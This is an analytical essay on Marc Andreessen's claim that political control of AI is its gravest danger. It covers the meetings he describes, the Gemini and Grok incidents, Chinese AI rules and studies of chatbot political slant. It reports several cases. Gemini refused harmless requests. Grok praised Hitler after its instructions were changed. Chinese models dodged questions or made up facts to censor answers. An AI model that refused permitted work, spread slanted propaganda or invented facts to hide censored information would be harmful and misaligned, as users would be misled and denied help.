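# Marc Andreessen's claim that political control of AI is its gravest danger

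## What Andreessen said, and the argument behind it

Marc Andreessen, an American technology investor, argues that political control of artificial intelligence is far more dangerous than political control of social media. He expects AI to become a "control layer", the system through which people will deal with schools, hospitals, banks and government offices, and which can therefore allow, refuse or shape what they get. Whoever controls its answers would then hold more power than any social media censor has had. His worry is AI censorship, in which a model's developer, its owner or a government deliberately restricts or slants its answers. He gives much less weight to the dangers that concern AI safety researchers, and he regards the best known of them, that an advanced AI system might kill people on a vast scale, as superstition.

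Andreessen co-created Mosaic, the first widely used web browser, and now runs the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, or a16z, with Ben Horowitz. The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump* lists the Democrats he supported for president, from Bill Clinton in 1996 to Hillary Clinton in 2016. In the summer of 2024 he endorsed Donald Trump, and he gave at least $4.5 million to pro-Trump campaign groups. He now sits on the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, according to *Beyond P(doom)*, a podcast page from CSIS, a Washington research institute.

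He also has money at stake. His firm funds companies that build AI, and in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Marc Andreessen* he says it invests in large language models, the technology behind chatbots, "as aggressively as we can". Rules on what models may say, or on who may build them, could reduce the value of those investments. In his 2023 essay for a16z, he described people whose policy views suit their income as "Bootleggers", after the smugglers who gained from Prohibition, alongside the sincere "Baptists". He fits the first description himself, but he also wrote there that impugning motives is not enough and that arguments deserve an answer on their merits. That applies to his own argument too.

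### The claim from 2023 to 2026

The essay, "Why AI Will Save the World", appeared on 6 June 2023, and Fortune (2023) highlighted the control-layer line the next day. Andreessen addressed five fears about AI: that it will kill everyone, ruin society through its harmful output, destroy jobs, deepen inequality, and help bad people do bad things. He rejected the first four and accepted the last. The phrase "the control layer for everything in the world" comes from his answer to the fear of harmful output. There he compared the effort to keep hate speech and misinformation out of chatbots to a decade of content moderation on social media. He wrote that the fight over what AI may say will matter more than the fight over social media "by a lot", and that "a small and isolated coterie of partisan social engineers" was already trying to settle it. He thus presented political control as a danger of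 the proposed remedy for harmful output and did not list it among the risks of AI itself.

In the essay, Andreessen also uses "alignment" in an unusual sense, to mean imposing someone's values on what a model says, and he asks whose values those are. Safety researchers use the word for the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers intend. Much of the quarrel comes from these two meanings, since a person can want reliable control over what an AI system does and still object to a developer's politics in its answers.

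In November 2024 he repeated the claim on Joe Rogan's podcast. The exact wording is uncertain, because a listener, Ben Averbook, circulated two versions. *Silicon Valley's Warning*, in Averbook's newsletter Curated Curiosity, has a hedged version, in which AI control "has the potential to be a thousand times worse" than social media censorship because AI will be "the control layer on everything". Averbook's post on X, reproduced in Hot Air's *Must Listen Marc Andreessen on Joe Rogan* (2024), omits the hedge and gives examples: "Your kids' education, your loans, your front door." Both versions contain the "control layer" phrase, the factor of a thousand and the comparison with social media, so it is reasonably safe to attribute those to him. In the same conversation he gave his account of the Biden administration's plans for AI, which a sympathetic blogger, in Power Line's *Is It Still a Conspiracy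 Theory If It's True* (2024), found "not at all clear".

Andreessen made his fullest statement of the claim in a December 2024 interview with Bari Weiss of The Free Press, a publication in which he and his wife were small early investors. He called political control of AI "a thousand times more dangerous" than political control of social media, then added "maybe a million times" (UnHerd, 2024). Neither figure rests on a calculation, and both compare AI only with social media. Hot Air (2024) quoted his reasoning at more length. He argued that people will deal with health care, education and government through AI, and that if that AI is politically controlled, they will live in a "China-style social credit system nightmare". He credited Elon Musk with the point that keeping a model to a political line means training it to lie. He concluded that the ultimate dystopia would be a world controlled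 by an AI "programmed to lie", and said "it's hard to imagine anything worse than that". He told Weiss that AI was "not in charge yet", but that things would go that way by default unless people fought it.

Andreessen was much calmer a month later in his interview with Fridman. About three hours and twenty minutes in, he listed "trillion-dollar questions", meaning questions whose answers could make or lose people a trillion dollars. They included large models against small ones, open against closed, financing, chips and the tendency of models to make things up. The list also included censorship, which covered what models may talk about and how often they lecture. He doubted that many countries would want to run their schools and hospitals on an AI trained on "the most extreme left-wing California politics". The list covers commercial uncertainties and does not rank dangers. The phrase "control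 layer" does not appear in the interview.

He also told Fridman that the danger had receded. He said the 2024 election had put America on a path where "things are going to be quite good", while the European Union was still trying to "lock in a political censorship regime on AI". If one election could change the outlook that much, the danger as Andreessen sees it depends heavily on who holds office, and another election could bring it back, with either the same politics or the opposite.

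Andreessen and Rogan (2026), in *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America*, returned to the subject in May. His firm's summary includes censorship, centralised power and China among the concerns they discussed, though its main theme is that AI's long-term effect will be overwhelmingly positive. The introduction to his June 2026 conversation with Michael Malice, a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI, Technology, and the Future of Humanity*, focuses on optimism and abundance. Neither summary contains a ranking of dangers, so the latest firm evidence of him making the comparison in its strong form is still from December 2024.

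### Two kinds of control

Andreessen's examples of the control layer include power over information, such as what a model tells a pupil about history or a voter about a candidate, and power over access, such as whether a bank lends or a front door opens. Social media companies had a great deal of power over information but little over access. A platform can hide a post or close an account, but it cannot decide whether a patient gets a scan. If AI censorship really would be a thousand times worse, most of the increase has to come from power over access.

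Almost all his evidence about AI concerns the information it gives people. He complained to Weiss about chatbots that deliver "patronizing moral lectures", and about Google's Gemini, which drew a black George Washington. Such examples show that a developer's choices affect what users see, but not that the same choices will one day control lending.

Andreessen cites a precedent from outside AI for control over access. He told Fridman that banks had closed the accounts of many officials from the first Trump administration, and of Trump's wife and son, and that the government had meant to put AI under the same regime as social media and the banks. If he is right, political pressure on a gatekeeper such as a bank can already shut people out of ordinary life without AI. That makes his fear more plausible, but it also means that AI would extend an existing power, and how far it would do so is in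 dispute.

### The lesson he draws from social media

Andreessen conceded in the a16z essay that every country outlaws some content, and that any service which carries speech will have restrictions. But he argues that to remove child pornography or incitement to violence, a company needs rules, people to enforce them, and penalties. Once these exist, in his view, officials and campaigners ask the company to use them on other things. This is why he says "the slippery slope is not a fallacy, it's an inevitability".

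Andreessen told Fridman how social media platforms came to restrict speech, drawing on his years on the board of Facebook, now Meta, and his investments in several other platforms. He said that rules against hate speech began with a racial slur that hardly anyone would defend, and grew to cover whatever made people uncomfortable, though only some people's discomfort counted. Rules against misinformation, he said, eventually led platforms to suppress the theory that the COVID virus came from a laboratory. He compared the moderation system to Tolkien's ring of power, which corrupts whoever wears it, and said, "If you have it, you are going to use it."

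Andreessen says much of the pressure came from government and needed no new law. His example is Libra, the digital currency that Facebook planned to launch. Two senators wrote to large banks, saying the banks were free to work with Facebook on it but that every part of their business would then face closer scrutiny. Andreessen considers this kind of informal threat more important than legislation, and he would expect officials to use it to steer an AI company.

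In the same interview, Andreessen dates the censorship regime from about 2013 to 2023 and credits its end to the newsletter platform Substack, Musk's purchase of Twitter and Mark Zuckerberg's changes at Meta. If a few people could loosen the limits within a decade, the limits were not bound to keep tightening. His history does support a narrower point, that the means of censorship stay in place and a very small number of owners can tighten or loosen the limits. That is still a reason to worry about AI, and it applies to owners he admires as well. When Fridman asked how Musk and Trump might avoid being corrupted by power, Andreessen agreed that the danger exists and said of Musk, "so far so good".

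Companies also limit chatbots partly to avoid embarrassment, not only out of political zeal. Fortune pointed to Tay, an early Microsoft chatbot that the company withdrew after it began producing racist language. The commercial motive to avoid such embarrassment does not obviously grow without end.

### The argument in five premises

Andreessen nowhere lists his premises, but his essay and interviews supply them all:

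1. AI will mediate most of people's dealings with institutions.
2. Whoever sets what the AI puts out steers those dealings.
3. A small, politically uniform group, or a government, will set it.
4. Limits on speech, once begun, keep growing.
5. The catastrophic risks of AI, meaning mass death or the permanent loss of human control, are either unreal or manageable.

The forecast that AI will stand between people and institutions is plausible, but Andreessen himself has doubted it for two of the three areas he named to Weiss. In Conversations with Tyler's *Marc Andreessen on AI and Dynamism* (January 2024), he told the economist Tyler Cowen that licensing rules and unions may keep AI out of health care and education, and he described that as the risk. He had made a similar complaint in the 2023 essay, naming housing, education and health care as the sectors where government does most to block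 new technology. If the blocking works, those sectors will have no control layer for anyone to capture.

As for steering, a hospital or bank that buys a model gives it its own instructions and answers to regulators and courts for the result. The developer's politics may well still affect the model's output, but they would be one influence among several, and their strength would need to be measured.

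Of Andreessen's premises, the one about a small group fits worst with his other beliefs. To show that nobody could ban AI, he wrote in the essay that it is only "math and code", that anyone can learn to build it from free courses, and that it will be everywhere, like air. A small group would struggle to censor a technology that widespread. He also told Fridman that at least six companies already had world-class models.

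Andreessen could answer this objection in two ways. He could argue that government might restrict AI to a few obedient firms, which he says Biden officials told him they intended. He could also argue that competition gives users no real choice if every competitor leans the same way. He did tell Weiss that the AI companies "were born woke" and that most of their employees share one outlook. The second answer seems better to me because it doesn't depend on disputed meetings and researchers can test it.

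If the first four premises are true, political control of AI would be much worse than political control of social media, because it would reach further into people's lives and would tend to tighten. But the premises don't establish how it compares with a disaster that kills a large part of humanity. Someone could, without contradiction, accept all four premises, and even the factor of a million, and also believe that AI has a one-in-ten chance of causing such a disaster. Calling political control of AI "a thousand times worse than social media censorship" compares it only with censorship, so to rank it above catastrophe, Andreessen also needs an estimate of the risk of catastrophe.

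Andreessen holds the fifth premise, which provides that estimate. He calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity "a profound category error", and he thinks that existing criminal law and AI-powered defences can deal with people who use AI to do harm. If he is wrong on either point, his ranking fails, even if his fear of censorship is well founded.

### Whether he ranks censorship first

Even leaving catastrophe aside, Andreessen's own statements don't quite support the word "gravest". In the 2023 essay, he wrote that the "single greatest risk of AI" is that China achieves global dominance in it and the West does not.

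This is partly the same worry. He argued that the Chinese Communist Party sees AI as a "mechanism for authoritarian population control" and means to export it through telecoms networks, loans and consumer apps. In 2023 he feared that Beijing would use AI to manage what people can say and do, and in 2024 he had a similar fear about American companies and officials. With Weiss, he used China as the model for the domestic version.

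But the United States could win the race and still end up with AI that serves one party. That outcome would avoid the greatest risk Andreessen named in 2023 but bring about the dystopia he described in 2024. A contest between states also involves military and economic power, which have little to do with what a chatbot is allowed to say.

Andreessen's remark to Weiss that it is "hard to imagine anything worse" comes closest to ranking censorship as the greatest danger. It describes how bad a world run by a lying AI would be, but not how likely that world is. His statements as a whole suggest that his greatest fear is political control of people through AI, with China as the main culprit in 2023 and American progressives in 2024. His remedies for the two are in tension. He wants the United States to counter China by driving AI into its economy and society "as fast and hard as we possibly can",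 but that would also build the control layer sooner, before anyone has settled who should govern it.

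## Reported episodes of political control over AI

Political control of AI can mean control over what a model says, or control over who may build, sell or use it. Most of the reported episodes involve only one of these, though Andreessen treats them as a single danger. The meetings that turned him against the Biden administration were about who may build AI.

### The White House meetings of May 2024

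Andreessen and Horowitz went to Washington in May 2024 to raise their concerns about AI policy. The journalist Ezra Klein later played a recording of Andreessen's account on his podcast, and Metacast's *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* provides a transcript. Andreessen says they could not see President Biden but met "very senior people" in the White House. He says the officials told them that AI would be limited to two or three large companies, which the government would directly regulate and control. According to Andreessen, they also said that there would be no start-ups and that people would no longer be able to write code and release it on the internet.

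Andreessen told Weiss that officials had also told him outright not to fund AI start-ups, according to TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was 'very scared' after meeting with the Biden administration*. In an exchange that Power Line reproduced, Rogan asked what one does after such a meeting, and Andreessen answered, "You endorse Donald Trump."

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, rejected the story soon afterwards on Weiss's podcast. "I don't think it's true, I don't know what he's referencing," he said, according to Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation*. Altman said that he and other companies had met with the administration, but that nobody there had proposed letting only a few obedient firms build AI. He also doubted that the administration was competent enough to carry out such a plan. Altman was describing different meetings, and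 OpenAI would presumably have been one of the favoured companies, so his denial is weak evidence about what Andreessen heard. It is some evidence against the idea that the White House and the big labs had already agreed on the arrangement.

Ben Buchanan, who had been Biden's adviser on AI, gave a more direct answer when Klein asked him about the recording in 2025. He said he had met Andreessen once and remembered him raising concerns about start-ups and competition. He neither confirmed nor flatly denied the words Andreessen reports, and pointed to the administration's public actions. Biden's executive order of October 2023 had a long section on competition, and government purchasing rules directed agencies to buy AI from a wide range of vendors. In about July 2024, two months after the meetings, the administration published a report on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone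 can download and run. The report found no evidence yet that would justify restricting these models, which is hard to reconcile with a settled plan to stop people releasing AI on the internet.

The closest thing to regulation that Buchanan could recall was a demand that the top few labs share their safety test results. TechCrunch described the sharing as voluntary, but Buchanan says the labs had to do it, hadn't asked for it, and in some cases disliked it.

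An earlier recording, made in July 2024, weeks after the meetings, suggests how the accounts might fit together. Mike Masnick, who writes about technology policy, quotes it in Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*. Horowitz named some of the officials he and Andreessen had met, including the chief of staff, Jeff Zients, and the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan. He complained that the White House thought it knew "that only a few companies will be able to field big models". This is a forecast about the economics of AI, and Buchanan made a similar one to Klein, saying that technical trends push the industry towards big companies. By the end of the year, Andreessen was describing a government decision. Officials may have made a prediction that he mistook for a plan, or they may have described both a prediction and a plan.

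Horowitz at the time and Buchanan later gave some support to the claim that the White House expected a few companies to dominate. Andreessen is still the only witness to say that it meant to forbid start-ups and control the surviving companies. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, endorsed that claim in March 2026 by posting "True". MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative media group, says his post drew nearly 60 million views. Sacks had not worked for Biden, so his endorsement is not first-hand evidence.

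The officials never carried out whatever plan they had. Biden left office in January 2025, and Trump repealed the 2023 order. In Andreessen's account of the meetings, nobody mentions control over what models may say. He infers it, reasonably, since a government that had licensed three companies could easily pressure them.

### Gemini and Grok

Andreessen's best-known example of control over speech involves a company acting on its own. In February 2024 Google let its chatbot, Gemini, create images of people. Users soon posted pictures of black Founding Fathers, a female pope and a dark-skinned German soldier of the Nazi era, and requests for images of white people often failed, according to MPR News' *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results 'offended our users'* (2024). Google paused the feature within about three weeks.

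Raghavan (2024) gave Google's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Because Google has users all over the world, it had tuned the tool to show a range of people when someone asked for, say, football players. The tuning didn't account for requests where a range makes no sense, such as those set in a particular historical period. The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, was blunter in a memo to staff, which Semafor published in *Google CEO calls AI tool's controversial responses 'completely unacceptable'*. He wrote that some responses had "shown bias" and, according to The Decoder's *Google boss Pichai calls history-distorting AI images "completely unacceptable"*, promised structural changes, new product policies and better checks before launch.

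Andreessen told Weiss that the result was "100% intentional". He argued, as UnHerd quotes him, that large groups of people inside AI companies decide on policies, write them down and build them into the systems, so what users experience is overwhelmingly what those people intended. He is right that the political slant came from a deliberate policy. Raghavan admits that Google tuned for diversity on purpose, and Semafor notes the complaint behind such tuning, that other companies' image tools had mostly drawn professionals as white and shown black people in stereotyped roles. But a company can choose a rule deliberately without foreseeing its results. Google probably didn't want the pictures of black Nazis that made the episode famous, since it is hard to think of a political programme, least of all a progressive one, that would call for them.

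No government took part, and public ridicule was enough to make Google withdraw the feature. Google restored the generation of images of people about six months later. The outcome is fairly reassuring, but it depended on mistakes that anyone could see at a glance. A slight political slant in a chatbot's summaries of tax policy would be harder to spot and less likely to draw public ridicule.

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, is an example of an owner's control from another political direction. TechCrunch notes that Andreessen's firm has backed xAI. In February 2025, users found an instruction in Grok's system prompt to ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation. A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that an operator gives a model before the user's first message. An xAI executive blamed an employee who had made the change without approval, and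 the company reversed it.

In May, Grok's replies to unrelated questions on X began to mention "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim Musk had promoted. xAI said that someone, whom it did not name, had made an unauthorised change directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company began publishing Grok's system prompts and promised that employees would no longer be able to change them without review.

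The worst episode followed in July. Musk had complained that Grok relied too much on the established media, and xAI told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days Grok was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts, withdrew the instruction and apologised. It said that an update, live for 16 hours, had restored old instructions that led Grok to echo extremist users. These included instructions to match the tone of the posts it was answering and not to be afraid of offending the politically correct.

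The July outputs look like Google's failure with the politics reversed, because xAI also wanted something milder than it got. The changes of February and May are closer to AI censorship, because somebody wrote a particular political line into the instructions. If xAI's explanations are true, one employee could change what a model told millions of people by typing a sentence or two; otherwise, the owner or his managers made the changes. Either way, very few people needed to agree, which supports Andreessen's worry about small groups better than his own examples do.

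### What governments require models to say

China has gone furthest in putting political control of speech into law. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require any service offered to the Chinese public to uphold "core socialist values". They forbid content that incites subversion of state power, undermines national unity or harms the country's image, along with obscenity and the promotion of terrorism.

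Enforcement begins before launch, when a company whose service could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. A technical standard from February 2024 sets out the tests. The company must keep one bank of questions that its model should refuse and another that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the first bank and no more than 5 per cent of the second. The second bank must cover subjects such as China's political system and history, so a company can't comply by making its model refuse all questions about them. If forbidden content still gets through, the company must stop it, correct the model and report the matter, and the authorities can suspend the service.

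Here the two kinds of control work together, because a company that fails the speech test loses access to the market. This is close to what Andreessen fears, though the rules apply to companies and do not themselves determine which citizens get a loan or a hospital bed.

The American government has tried a much weaker method, aimed at the slant that Andreessen complains of. In July 2025 Trump signed an order called Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government, which covers the language models that federal agencies buy. Vendors must follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, and the order gives "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as its leading example of a dogma that violates neutrality. It cites the pictures of popes and Founding Fathers without naming Google. An agency that ends a contract because the vendor broke these terms can charge the vendor for removing the system.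 The White House budget office issued guidance on the order to agencies in December 2025.

A government may reasonably set standards for what it buys, and the order leaves private customers free to use any model. But a company that sells everyone the same model has a reason to make it acceptable to its largest customer. Officials also have to judge which answers are neutral. An administration that singles out its opponents' doctrine as the typical bias has already made a political judgement, and a later administration could keep the purchasing rule and name a different doctrine.

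### Who may use the strongest models

In 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, sought guarantees that the military would not use its AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. According to Fortune (2026), the Pentagon responded by labelling the company a "supply chain risk", and within hours OpenAI signed a deal that it said contained the same restrictions in another form. Trump also ordered federal agencies on 27 February to stop using Anthropic's products, according to MRC Free Speech America. Two days later Sacks endorsed Andreessen's story about an earlier administration threatening AI companies, which helped the Trump administration attack Anthropic.

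In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that it said could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Despite the boycott, federal agencies rushed to get it, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, suggested licensing AI models as the government licenses medicines. Technology executives objected, and the order that Trump signed on 2 June was far milder. It invites developers to voluntarily give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days (an earlier draft had proposed 90) before they release them to other trusted partners. The stated purpose is to assess what the models could do in cyberattacks.

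CSIS doubted that the order would change much, since most large developers had already agreed to let the Commerce Department test their models. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, argued that it amounted to compulsory licensing. Events soon supported Ball's view. That same month the administration used export controls against Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Masnick reports that the company had to turn both off, even though the National Security Agency was finding them useful. OpenAI then limited GPT-5.6 to a small set of American companies at the government's request.

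Neither restriction seems to have lasted. Smillie (2026) reported on 9 July, in *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.*, that OpenAI had changed its plans during talks with the administration before going ahead. Altman did not say what the changes were. By September he was calling the voluntary review of OpenAI's next model, Astra, a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). In November Anthropic released a later version of Fable for general use.

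Masnick accuses Andreessen and Horowitz of inconsistency. He writes that they backed Trump because, they said, Biden would restrict the most powerful models and pick a few winners, and that Trump has now done "a much dumber and much worse version" of that. When he published his article on 29 June, he could find no sign that either man regretted the choice. He concludes that they never cared about policy and only wanted a president who took their calls. He relies on an interview with another investor, Jason Calacanis, who said he was explaining Silicon Valley's outlook, not giving his own. The interview and the lack of stated regret are both weak evidence of what Andreessen thinks, but the comparison between the two administrations doesn't depend on his motives.

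The obvious defence is that a security review is not censorship. The June order concerns cyberattacks, and Ball attributes the restrictions to real alarm at what the models can do. There is no report that officials asked for different answers about politics. Horowitz had left room for such a step in July 2024, when he said the government should regulate "when things start happening that do need regulation". A model that can break into every major operating system arguably meets that condition, whereas officials in 2024 were dealing largely with predictions.

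This answers the charge of censorship, but it doesn't support Andreessen's contrast between the two administrations. The plan he says he heard in May 2024 was also a plan to control access, and Klein thought the dispute behind it was about keeping dangerous models in check. If security justifies the restrictions of 2026, it could have justified some of what horrified him in 2024. The remaining difference is in extent. On his account, Biden's officials meant to close the field to start-ups permanently, whereas Trump's held back the strongest models of two large companies for weeks or months.

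Control over access can also lead to control over speech without anyone announcing it. Ball says that nobody, including the administration, knows what a company must do to get approval, and CSIS notes that the order gives the White House chief of staff a part in deciding which models it covers. A company therefore has good reason to please the people it is negotiating with. Andreessen described the same kind of unwritten pressure in his story about Libra. OpenAI has not said what it changed in its talks, so outsiders cannot check whether the changes were only about security.

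These cases came to light because the results were absurd, because someone complained or because a government published its rules. A developer or official who slanted a model more skillfully would leave no such evidence. The episodes show that companies, owners and governments with opposing politics have all tried to control AI, but not how common the practice is. No one involved measured whether the answers changed readers' minds.

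## What measurements and experiments show about slanted AI

To learn whether chatbots' ordinary answers lean to one side, and whether the lean changes anyone's mind, researchers have had to run tests.

### Whether the models lean

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall ran the largest test with human judges in *Measuring perceived slant in large language models* (2025). They put questions on 30 political topics to 24 models and showed the answers, in pairs, to 10,007 Americans, who made 180,126 judgements. Respondents, including many Democrats, thought that nearly all the models leaned left. They judged one widely used model to lean left on 24 of the 30 topics.

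*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) breaks the results down by company. Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven. Respondents perceived the strongest slant in OpenAI's models, four times as strong as in Google's, and the second strongest in those of Musk's xAI. Average ratings of Google's models and those of the Chinese company DeepSeek were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

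Republicans weren't the only ones who noticed a slant, which makes it less likely that the slant was mainly a matter of their perception. The researchers also chose topics such as the death penalty and school vouchers, where people can agree on the facts and still disagree, so a preference for accuracy doesn't easily explain the result. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, the answers became more ambivalent and readers found them less slanted. So a short instruction can reduce political slant, and presumably another could increase it.

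AI companies report much less slant in their own tests. For *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), OpenAI wrote about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five prompts per topic ranging from charged liberal to charged conservative. One of its models graded the answers from 0 to 1 on faults such as stating political opinions as its own or covering one side more fully. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower. Bias appeared mostly in answers to emotionally charged prompts, and charged liberal prompts produced the most.

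OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT responses show any political bias. That figure counts every response, including recipes and computer code, so it partly reflects how rarely people ask about politics and doesn't measure how likely a political answer is to be slanted.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tested six models on 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing sides, such as two requests for persuasive essays, and used a Claude model to judge whether both requests got equally good help. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97 per cent of pairs, Grok 4 in 96, Anthropic's own two models in 95 and 94, GPT-5 in 89 and Meta's Llama 4 in 66. The Claude models ran with their system prompt, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one. Llama's low score is less certain than the rest, because Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in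 Claude* reports that two AI graders disagreed most about that model.

Hall, one of the three academics behind the large survey, argues in *AI's Political Architecture* that companies should not grade themselves. He says AI graders often disagree with ordinary Americans about what is slanted. Anthropic found that GPT-5 agreed with its Claude grader on even-handedness 92 per cent of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85 per cent of the time. But two models can agree with each other and both differ from the public. Hall is a paid adviser to the cryptocurrency arm of Andreessen's firm, though he says that work is unrelated to this research.

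In June 2026 the Washington Post put the academics' questions to newer models. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, asked for answers of at most 30 words and checked by hand whether each contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 per cent of its answers, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70 per cent, Claude Opus 4.8 in 43 per cent and Grok 4.3 in 40 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93 per cent. Arya, a model that the right-wing site Gab built on "conservative principles", gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones.

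Those numbers depend heavily on the setup. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a rerun that removed the Post's conditions one by one. The last step also dropped questions on which few people in one party hold the view attributed to that party, such as whether America should conquer territory for resources.

| Conditions | GPT-5.5, left-leaning arguments only | Claude Opus 4.8, left-leaning arguments only |
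|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80% | 43.3% |
| Rerun without the 30-word limit | 62% | 16.7% |
| Rerun without any of the Post's instructions | 34% | 9.3% |
| The same, without fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

Some slant remained, however. An answer can mention both sides and still favour one. Under stricter scoring, 67.4 per cent of GPT-5.5's answers in the last condition were at least somewhat left of centre, though only 10.5 per cent were solidly left. Claude took no side in 81.1 per cent of its answers. AI models also did this scoring, so Hall's objection applies here too. Overall, the evidence indicates that most leading American models lean mildly left, with large differences between them. It doesn't support Andreessen's charge of extreme left-wing politics.

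### Why the tests disagree

Grok 4 was among the most even-handed models in Anthropic's test, but when Hall and his colleagues repeated their survey in late summer 2025, respondents rated Grok the most left-leaning of the major models. Both results can be right, because a model may write equally good essays for and against the death penalty when users request them and still favor one side when a user asks whether to abolish it.

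Questionnaires make a model agree or disagree with short statements, which brings out a default preference that a longer answer might balance or hide. The total score can also mislead. *Large language models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent* compares 31 models with legislators, judges and a representative sample of American voters. The models' overall partisan preference looked small only because extreme views on some topics cancelled out extreme views on others. Such a model could score as moderate on a questionnaire and still give a one-sided answer to someone who asks only about immigration.

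Of these measures, ratings of real answers are the most useful for judging Andreessen's claim, because they come closest to measuring what users read. But they record readers' impressions, and as Hall concedes, readers may not see an accurate answer as neutral.

### When a slant is censorship

None of these tests can show that anyone intended the slant. The LessWrong essay lists several other possible causes. Models learn to defer to expert consensus, which on climate change or vaccines now sounds liberal in America. Companies train one model for users in many countries, where public health care is often uncontroversial. Training a model to avoid bigotry may also make it wary of ordinary conservative views that appear near bigoted ones online. The essay also gives some weight to the politics of AI companies' staff, but mostly as an unintended influence.

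Grok is the best evidence that an AI's political slant can differ from what its owner intended. Musk promotes it as an antidote to "woke" AI, but it gives left-leaning answers more often than right-leaning ones. However, The Decoder notes that Grok took an exclusively right-leaning position on transgender rights, matching Musk's own, and infers that someone intervened. That is plausible, but a single topic is weak evidence for it.

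The case for intent is stronger in China, where the law requires political restrictions. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five American ones, repeating each in 100 separate conversations. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 per cent of the questions, DeepSeek about 36, Ernie Bot 32 and ChatGLM 10. The American models refused between 0 and 2.8 per cent.

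Pan and Xu also counted answers that missed every key fact. DeepSeek had the highest rate, about 22 per cent, against 6 to 10 per cent for the American models. Some of these answers disputed the question, some left out the censored part, and some were made up. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons, and a user who had never heard of Liu would have no reason to suspect censorship.

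The researchers then tested innocent explanations for the refusals. If gaps in Chinese-language training data were the cause, asking in English should have removed most refusals, but switching language made much less difference than switching from a Chinese model to an American one. If the Chinese models were simply weaker or more cautious, they should also have refused harmless questions, but on 30 less sensitive topics their refusal rates were much closer to those of the American models. ChatGLM, which refused least, came out before China's content rules took effect. Pan and Xu stress that they have not proved the rules caused the refusals, but deliberate compliance is easily the best explanation.

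Newer Chinese models show this slant too. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tests whether models will help with political claims, including claims critical of China that appear in mainstream Western reporting. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96 per cent of requests involving benign claims and 18 per cent of requests involving claims critical of China. For ten of the 19 models tested, compliance fell by less than 10 percentage points.

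This censorship may depend on who runs the model. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' answers to 100 questions on subjects sensitive in China. DeepSeek-R1's answers differed markedly from those of other, mostly Western models, but the version hosted by Amazon's cloud service did not show the same gap. On sensitive American topics, neither version stood out. So a government can control the service its own companies offer but lose control of a model once others can host it.

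Governments can also influence models they don't regulate. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, matched 1.64 per cent of the Chinese-language documents in a large public training dataset to news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. They then trained a small American model, Llama 2, further on scripted articles. After 6,400 examples, almost 80 per cent of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. They also found that commercial models answered questions about China's leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese than when asked the same questions in English.

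In this case, a state's political control over the press slants the output of a company's AI on another continent, even if nobody at that company chose the slant. Andreessen worries about the few people who set an AI company's policies, but political influence can also come from outside the company. Removing those people or changing their politics would therefore not be enough to end political influence over AI.

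### Whether slanted answers change minds

The comparison of 31 models also included a randomised experiment on whether a chatbot's slant influences voters. Voters who discussed political issues with a chatbot to get information became up to 5 percentage points more likely to express the chatbot's preference. This result is the closest to Andreessen's concern, because the chatbot was not openly campaigning.

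In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher and colleagues (2024) had Democrats and Republicans talk with a neutral chatbot or one deliberately made liberal or conservative while they formed opinions on unfamiliar political topics and divided a city's budget. People moved towards the biased chatbot's side even when it opposed their own party's. People are probably easier to sway on unfamiliar topics, because they have no settled view to defend, but much of local government consists of such topics.

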